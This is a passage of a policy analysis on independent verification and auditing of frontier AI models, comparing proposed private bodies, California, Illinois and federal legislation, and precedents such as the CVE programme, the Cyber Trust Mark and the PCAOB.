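Others worry that SAFA would protect its founders from competition. Axios points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Thomas thinks this fear is exaggerated, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing can afford the tests. Hassabis would also exempt any model below the frontier.

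These replies mostly answer the complaint about cost, but the content of a standard could still favour whoever writes it. For example, SAFA could require every developer to monitor how people use its model and to fix dangerous faults after release. Google could do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not do it for copies that other people had downloaded. The risk might justify the rule, but the rule would also remove a source of cheap competition. Open-source developers would have good reason to distrust it if they had no part in writing it. Hassabis wanted them to have seats on the board of his proposed body, and SAFA could do the same.

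SAFA might also have little influence abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. On September 22, two days before The Information described SAFA, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Nguyen and colleagues also think the public would distrust tests that covered only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignored concerns such as privacy and jobs.

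Hassabis hoped that an American start would encourage other countries to agree on shared standards. That is possible, particularly for narrow technical matters such as how to report a hacking test. Britain's AI Security Institute could compare SAFA's results with its own without accepting SAFA's authority. Google's plan for countries to recognise one another's approvals would be harder, because it assumes that each country issues official approvals. A SAFA certificate would come from a private group and would not bind the European Commission.

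## Laws that give private verifiers a public role

SAFA could not make a developer take its tests. Some legislatures have tried having private organisations check AI companies while the government either decides who is qualified to do so or requires the companies to hire a checker. California has passed a law on who counts as a qualified verifier but lets developers decide whether to use one. Illinois requires an outside audit but leaves developers to find a competent auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to hire a federally licensed verifier.

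### How SB 813 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency is responsible for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs).

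By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and its criteria for judging applicants, and develop procedures for removing an IVO. The law sets no deadline for the first IVO, so the first assessments might come well after January 2028.

To become an IVO, a nonprofit that tests models for hacking ability, for example, would send the agency evidence of its qualifications and a description of the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The agency would consider whether the nonprofit could assess the risks of an AI system, had enough technical experts, managed its conflicts of interest and was free from control by the companies it assessed. The nonprofit could charge developers reasonable market rates, but the payment could not depend on the result.

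Each IVO proposes its own tests rather than using ones written by the state, so two IVOs could examine the same model quite differently. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to do this for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and relies on working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but consumer and labour groups have no guaranteed place, so developers may have more say than the public over the criteria for the IVOs that check them.

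The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- false statements in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The list does not include a disaster involving a model that the IVO had approved, although the agency could treat one as evidence of incompetence. After its first year, an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence.

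A developer gains little from the law itself. It doesn't have to hire an IVO, and an IVO has no right to see a model that the developer wants to keep private. A developer that hires one could show the assessment to customers and insurers. If someone sued over harm from the model, the audit's use of a standard identified under the law would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

### The legal shield that lawmakers removed

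The original bill would have given certified developers much more. In an April 2025 version described by the law firm Pillsbury, private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would certify developers, who would then receive legal protection. In one early text, certification of a model created a rebuttable presumption that its developer had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

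If a certified model had helped someone attack a hospital, an injured patient would have needed enough evidence of carelessness to overcome that presumption. The final law has no such presumption, so a jury can decide how much weight the audit deserves. An audit that found serious weaknesses might help the patient.

The change resolves the most serious objection to the original bill, that a lenient certificate could prevent victims from getting compensation. But it also removes the strongest reason for a developer to hire a verifier. Insurers and large customers could provide another reason, as they did for UL, though SB 813 doesn't require them to ask for an IVO's assessment.

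### A registry for auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

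SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A nonprofit that only measured AI models' hacking ability would probably not be doing covered audits. The bill lets an IVO register without doing compliance audits, a provision meant to accommodate such testers.

AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency decides that the hope of a job had already impaired their independence. This restriction is much weaker than the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

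The registry could also be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

### Which states require an outside auditor

California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically for frontier developers. All three laws are built around published safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Advocates pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, but neither final law includes it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

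| Law | Main disclosures | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Safety framework and incident reports | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Safety framework, incident reports and a summary of each audit | Required every year from January 1, 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |

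SB 53 gives private standards a small public role. A large developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If SAFA published a method for testing hacking ability, a developer could cite it there. The law relies on developers to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies try to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, supports this approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

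Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

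Auditors in Illinois must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. They get access to the records they reasonably need. Their reports must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and name the people who did the audit.

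The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. If a developer promises in its framework to give a model 100 attempts at each hacking task, but its staff allow only 20, the auditor should report the difference. If the developer had promised only 20, it would probably have complied, even if 20 were far too few to show what the model could do. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. The Illinois audit is still an improvement on a voluntary certificate, because the developer can't skip it and has to publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

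### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It would place duties on three tiers of developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the lowest tier covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

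A "large" developer is one that has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. In the earlier example, the IVO could object to a framework that promised only 20 attempts.

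The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives IVOs much stronger powers than SB 813 does. A very large developer would have to give an IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, including for models it used only internally. This requirement could have covered the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access.

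An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. Having a federal official issue the order should help the bill comply with constitutional limits on private power.

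However, the bill gives IVOs a lot of discretion. It counts safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO expected a model to produce $100 billion in benefits a year, it could in principle accept a 5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be $50 billion. Another IVO might find that risk outrageous. Federal officials could limit this discretion when they set minimum requirements for assessments, but they would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Congress had left open.

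The computing threshold is another weakness. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, and a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not count as a frontier model under the bill. The responsible official could raise the threshold but not lower it.

On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The endorsement makes it harder for opponents to argue that audits are unworkable, though OpenAI did not commit to the whole bill.

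The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress takes over in January 2027. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

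Assessments would take time to begin even if the bill passed quickly. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late December. Once the first IVO with room for a client received its licence, very large developers would have a year to hire one. If that licence came in mid-2028, the duty to hire an IVO would begin in mid-2029.

### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for the AI they buy. SB 813 might survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

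Earlier federal attempts to limit state AI laws were broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The case for a single rule is reasonable. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a single rule as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 813, pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that states could adopt technically incompatible ideas of best practice. Virginia is also studying a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A developer that had to satisfy several such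 systems might spend more on paperwork without making its models any safer.

But the timing could leave a gap. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the override applied immediately, the Illinois audits due in January 2028 would never begin, and the federal compliance audits would not have to start until mid-2028. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent began would close the gap.

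### Experts chosen by the regulator

In the European Union, the regulator chooses the outside expert. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer has complied with the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations on its behalf and can request access to the model, including its source code. According to Stan, the EU appointed 60 experts in June, and they are one source of evaluators.

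A European developer can't choose a lenient expert or dismiss one for writing a harsh report. But the Commission evaluates a model when it sees a reason to, while an American IVO under the FRONTIER Act would monitor a very large developer continuously. A problem with no outward signs might therefore go undetected for longer under the European system.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its own IVO, so IVOs might compete by being easy to satisfy. Suppose a model has a flaw that each IVO has an 80% chance of treating as disqualifying. With one IVO, the developer has a 20% chance of approval. With four IVOs that judge independently, the chance that at least one would approve the model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The developer would need some idea of which IVO would approve the model, but it could learn a good deal from the IVOs' published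 methods and from conversations before signing a contract.

Supporters see competition as an advantage. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that backed SB 813, described the bill's approach as flexible and market-based, with the state setting the goals and independent experts checking the results. IVOs could compete to find better tests, and a developer could replace an IVO whose methods were out of date. This seems most likely to work if customers and insurers can tell a demanding IVO from a lenient one, because otherwise developers will have little reason to pay for the demanding one.

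The FRONTIER Act would put a stronger check on IVOs than SB 813 would. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether IVOs remained independent of the AI industry.

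The threat of revocation would encourage IVOs to report problems, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. And it would work slowly if officials waited for a disaster before questioning an IVO's judgement. If an IVO approved five models, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 95% chance that none of them caused one in a given year. Officials would need to repeat some of the assessments themselves or pay someone else to do so. Assigning IVOs to developers would deal with the problem more directly, as it did in Gujarat, but neither law provides for it.

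### Too few auditors

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposed an early version of AB 1405, calling the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They argued that auditors needed agreed standards, professional credentials and real consequences for misconduct. California's two laws provide some of these, though TechNet also opposed SB 813.

Qualified auditors are in short supply. Illinois gave developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare, and its audits will begin the day California's criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) are due. Large accounting firms could fill some of the gap because they already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they have less experience testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract such work to specialists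 while remaining responsible for the result.

Supporters argue that waiting would leave the public with even less. Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813, accepts no money from corporations, including frontier developers. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, it argues for IVOs on the grounds that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. A legal duty to hire auditors would also give people a reason to enter the profession. However, if the duty takes effect well before there are enough qualified people, the first auditors may sign reports on subjects they barely understand.

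### Which harms the auditors would look for

The Center for Democracy and Technology wants assessment schemes to cover the most important ways AI causes harm and the harms that affect people most. The frontier laws are narrower than that. The three state laws concentrate on the most severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill would not require an IVO to check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people one at a time.

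SB 813 applies to AI systems of every kind, so a Californian IVO could examine medical advice if a developer asked it to. This breadth makes an IVO's task harder. The center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend to, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. A verifier designated for its knowledge of hacking might be a poor judge of a medical chatbot, so California would do well to limit each designation to the risks the IVO has shown it can assess.

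## What survives a change of government

Federal officials would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, and a later president could replace those officials with people who wanted different tests or none. Supporters of private testing see continuity as one of its main advantages, because a new administration can't simply dismiss the directors of an independent nonprofit.

Suppose a private body begins testing frontier models in 2027 and a new president takes office in January 2029. To carry on as before, the body would need money, trained staff, its test data, access to new models, legal recognition and public trust. It could easily keep some and lose others. Even with ample money and good staff, it couldn't do much if developers stopped giving it access to their models, and its results might have little effect if regulators no longer recognised them.

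### Trump v. Slaughter

For about 90 years, Congress could set up federal agencies run by commissioners whom the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the FTC.

On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it issues rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues on behalf of the United States.

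An AI commission that could block a release would almost certainly do at least one of these things. A commission that only measured models and published the results might not, but the Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends. On the same day, it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get this exemption.

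Congress can still make it harder for a president to control a commission. For example, it could require four of five votes to change a testing rule, so at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. The president could dismiss the members who objected, but the remaining three could not change the rule until the Senate confirmed a replacement. They also could not tighten the rule if a new danger appeared. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements might prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

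### What a private board can protect

Thomas concludes that the most reliable source of independence is now the private body's own board, because the president can't remove its members. He would give them staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board dismiss them. If the terms lasted six years and a third of them ended every two years, replacing a majority would take two rounds of appointments.

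But under the private nondelegation doctrine, even an independent board's rules would bind developers only after a government agency had approved them. In Thomas's plan, the supervising agency would also approve the budget and could veto candidates for the board. A hostile supervising agency could therefore leave every director in place and still reject the board's tests or not answer its proposals.

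Thomas accepts that the supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power. He proposes limits on how the supervisor may edit the private body's rules, along with public comment and court review. These safeguards would probably help more against a supervisor that interfered too much than against one that did nothing. SAFA would have no supervisor, so it could not lose an approval when the government changed, but its standards would have no legal force.

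### The funding scare at the CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each known software flaw its own number. If a hospital's security scanner finds a flaw, the hospital can use the number to look up the fix. MITRE, a private nonprofit, manages the programme under a federal contract.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE told the CVE programme's board that the government did not intend to renew the contract. The next day, several longtime board members announced a new nonprofit to take over the programme. The CVE Foundation (2025) said in its launch statement that they had spent a year planning for this possibility because they worried about relying on a single government sponsor.

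The foundation could not have taken over that week. *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) found that the foundation's website was less than a day old and contained only the announcement. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ended the immediate crisis by extending MITRE's contract (Pandagle, *CISA Announces Renewed Funding Contract for MITRE-Backed Program*, 2025). The foundation later said it would be ready to launch in December.

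CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program* attributes the near-loss of MITRE's funding to an apparent bureaucratic mix-up over the contract. The episode therefore does little to show that the new administration wanted to close the CVE catalogue, but it is good evidence that a private operator with one public funder can come within a day of losing its money.

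The catalogue's data was at less risk than its funding. Computer Weekly reported that MITRE was still updating the catalogue on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, while the contract was in doubt. Anyone could have kept a copy of the existing entries. Agreeing on who should number new flaws would have been harder. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains* warns that several competing databases would cause confusion, since the catalogue is useful mainly because everyone uses the same one. If two successors gave the same flaw different numbers, a hospital might think it had two problems or miss the fix for one.

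### UL and the Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, that meet federal cybersecurity standards. The FCC approved the programme in March 2024, under President Biden, and relied on private organisations to run most of it. In December it chose UL Solutions as lead administrator, to recommend standards and test procedures. Other private administrators would decide which products could carry the label.

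Six months later, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, ordered a national security inquiry into UL and other administrators over possible ties to China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme, citing UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its test sites in China. UL withdrew on December 19, 2025. In its letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *UL Solutions Withdraws as Lead Administrator for FCC's Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the company said it had delivered "many of the foundational elements" of the role and mentioned "other considerations".

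The FCC had a plausible reason to ask about laboratories in China, since the label was supposed to tell buyers which devices were secure. When it announced UL's withdrawal in January 2026, it reported no finding against the company. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had already left in August, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026).

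In April 2026 the FCC chose ioXt Alliance, an American nonprofit, to replace UL. The FCC kept UL's recommendations and planned to publish them for comment, so some of the technical work survived. The programme had never depended on federal money. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the administrators share the costs, ioXt accepts the risk of losing money and the government keeps "ultimate control". A cut in federal spending would therefore have done little harm, but the FCC could still stop the programme by pausing its own decisions.

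Shoppers still could not buy a product with the Cyber Trust Mark label in October 2026, 31 months after the FCC approved the programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, reported that officials were still working on testing requirements. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, reported that the commission then prepared a notice for November 23, eleven months after UL had left. In it, the commission asked, among other things, what should happen when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority.

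UL could absorb the loss because it had thousands of other customers. A small AI tester that relied on federal recognition for most of its work might have had to close.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies including Enron. It is a private nonprofit funded mostly by fees on the companies whose audits it oversees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five board members, can remove them at will, and approves its rules and budget.

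In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Opponents argued that the closure did not belong in a budget bill. *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), by Acito, Asay, Bailey and other academics and former officials, pointed out that closing the PCAOB would not save Congress any money, because Congress did not fund it. The group expected the SEC to charge similar fees for the same work.

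On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the section was a policy change and would need 60 votes, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. A budget measure needs only a simple majority, and the section had little chance of getting 60 votes. The PCAOB's private funding supported the opponents' case, but a Senate procedure saved the organisation.

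The administration could change the PCAOB's leadership without Congress. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to step down, and she left on July 22. The next day Atkins (2025), in *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process*, invited candidates for all five seats. The SEC later appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY, as chair, along with three other new members.

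The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. The SEC cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, according to CFO Dive. Even after the cut, the chair was due to earn about $323,000. The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about an eighth less than in 2025, but the SEC has yet to approve it (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

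The new board also proposed dropping some of the 2024 quality-control requirements. One would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn reported in August 2026 that the PCAOB was about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

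The PCAOB's private status did not keep its leaders and policies the same after the change of government. These changes don't prove that audits will get worse. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that a new administration often changes the board, and Logothetis says he wants to return to the basics of rigorous auditing. Voters may reasonably expect a new government to influence a body with such broad legal powers.

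### What the three organisations kept

The cases match the six requirements only roughly. The closest equivalents to model access are reports of software flaws, audit files, and devices to test.

| | CVE catalogue | Cyber Trust Mark | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Kept, after a federal extension | No federal money to lose; administrators bear the costs | Kept, with cuts |
| Staff | MITRE continued to run it | ioXt replaced UL | New leaders and a smaller workforce |
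| Data and methods | Kept, in public | UL's recommendations kept for review | Kept, but the new board wants to change some standards |
| Access | Updates continued | No labelled products yet | Kept its legal power to inspect |
| Legal recognition | Little needed; users chose to rely on it | UL gave up its role | Kept, by law |
| Public trust | Probably damaged | Unclear | Unclear |

The data and technical work lasted best, partly because other people could use them without the original organisation. The PCAOB's legal powers also survived, since removing them would have required an act of Congress. Contracts, appointments and official roles were much less secure because a single agency could change them. The evidence on trust is weak. The strongest sign of damage to trust is that some of the CVE programme's board members no longer wanted to depend on the government.

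### Pressure on AI developers

A private AI tester also has to worry about government action against the developers that give it access. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In June the Commerce Department followed with export controls, which Axios described as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other developers.

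If a private body had written a standard requiring those safeguards, a developer that followed it might have lost its military contracts, and the body could not have compensated the developer. If membership were worth $5 million a year to a developer with $500 million in federal contracts, even a 1% chance of losing the contracts would cancel out the benefit. The developer might then leave or quietly ask for a weaker standard, even if no official pressured the tester.

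The government could put pressure on testers too. The FCC began asking UL, then a 131-year-old American company, about its business in China. A tester with foreign staff, donors or offices, such as Britain's Apollo Research, could face similar questions. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for some cyber and biological tests. A private body that relied on such tests would need the government to keep approving some of its staff as well as its rules.

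### Keeping the tests

The CVE catalogue was easy to preserve because its entries were public. AI testers often keep their tasks secret to prevent leakage, so if a tester closes, there may be no copy elsewhere. Testers could store encrypted copies with a university or a foreign testing institute, together with the scoring rules and records of earlier results.

Classified tests are harder to keep when the government changes. Suppose a private body uses 300 hacking tasks, 100 of them supplied by the NSA. If a new administration ended the arrangement, the body would keep the other 200 but might lose every task that covered an attack method known only to intelligence agencies. It could then no longer compare new models with old ones on those methods.

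Scale AI's DualChem benchmark is in a better position because Scale holds the questions and, depending on its contract, could presumably keep using them if its partnership with the government ended. A private body would be safer if its main results came from tests like this and classified tests supplemented them.

### Whether private testing delays public testing

Even a private body that survived several administrations could make it harder for the government to rebuild its own testing. The simplest reason is that, as Thomas points out, Congress doesn't let civil servants earn what good AI engineers can earn elsewhere. If a well-funded private body hired ten of the federal centre's best testers, a later government might not be able to hire them back.

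Acito and colleagues made a similar point about audit inspectors in defending the PCAOB. They argued that it had taken many years to train its staff and that few senior people would move to the SEC on government salaries. The PCAOB could also inspect audit firms in 58 foreign jurisdictions, including China, under agreements that the SEC lacked. They used these facts to argue against abolishing a successful private body, but the facts also show how difficult it can be for a government to take over work it has left to a private organisation for two decades.

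Another risk is that members of Congress who see a private body testing every major model will find it easier to leave the federal centre's budget as it is. The centre would then fall further behind, which would strengthen the argument for relying on the private body.

The opposing view is that private testing can preserve skills and methods until a government wants them. This is plausible, especially after the turnover and secrecy at the federal centre. If testers who lost their government jobs went to work on products at AI developers, they might stop doing public-interest testing. At a nonprofit, they could continue to publish, train younger staff and keep a consistent series of results. A later government could contract with the nonprofit or adopt its tests. The FCC did something like this when it kept UL's recommendations after UL left.

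A private body's effect on independent testing probably depends on where its staff would otherwise have worked. Recruiting from AI developers adds to the number of independent testers, but recruiting mainly from the federal centre may just move testers somewhere with less public control. Qualified researchers are scarce, so a private body would probably recruit from both.

The terms of a private body's funding could reduce the damage by giving the government a free licence to use the body's unclassified tests, requiring the body to document its methods well enough for another team to repeat them, and paying for its staff to spend a year or two at the federal centre. Unlike SAFA as planned, Thomas's plan would also give Congress a reason to pay for skilled government testers, because a supervisor built around the centre would need its own testers to judge the private body's work.
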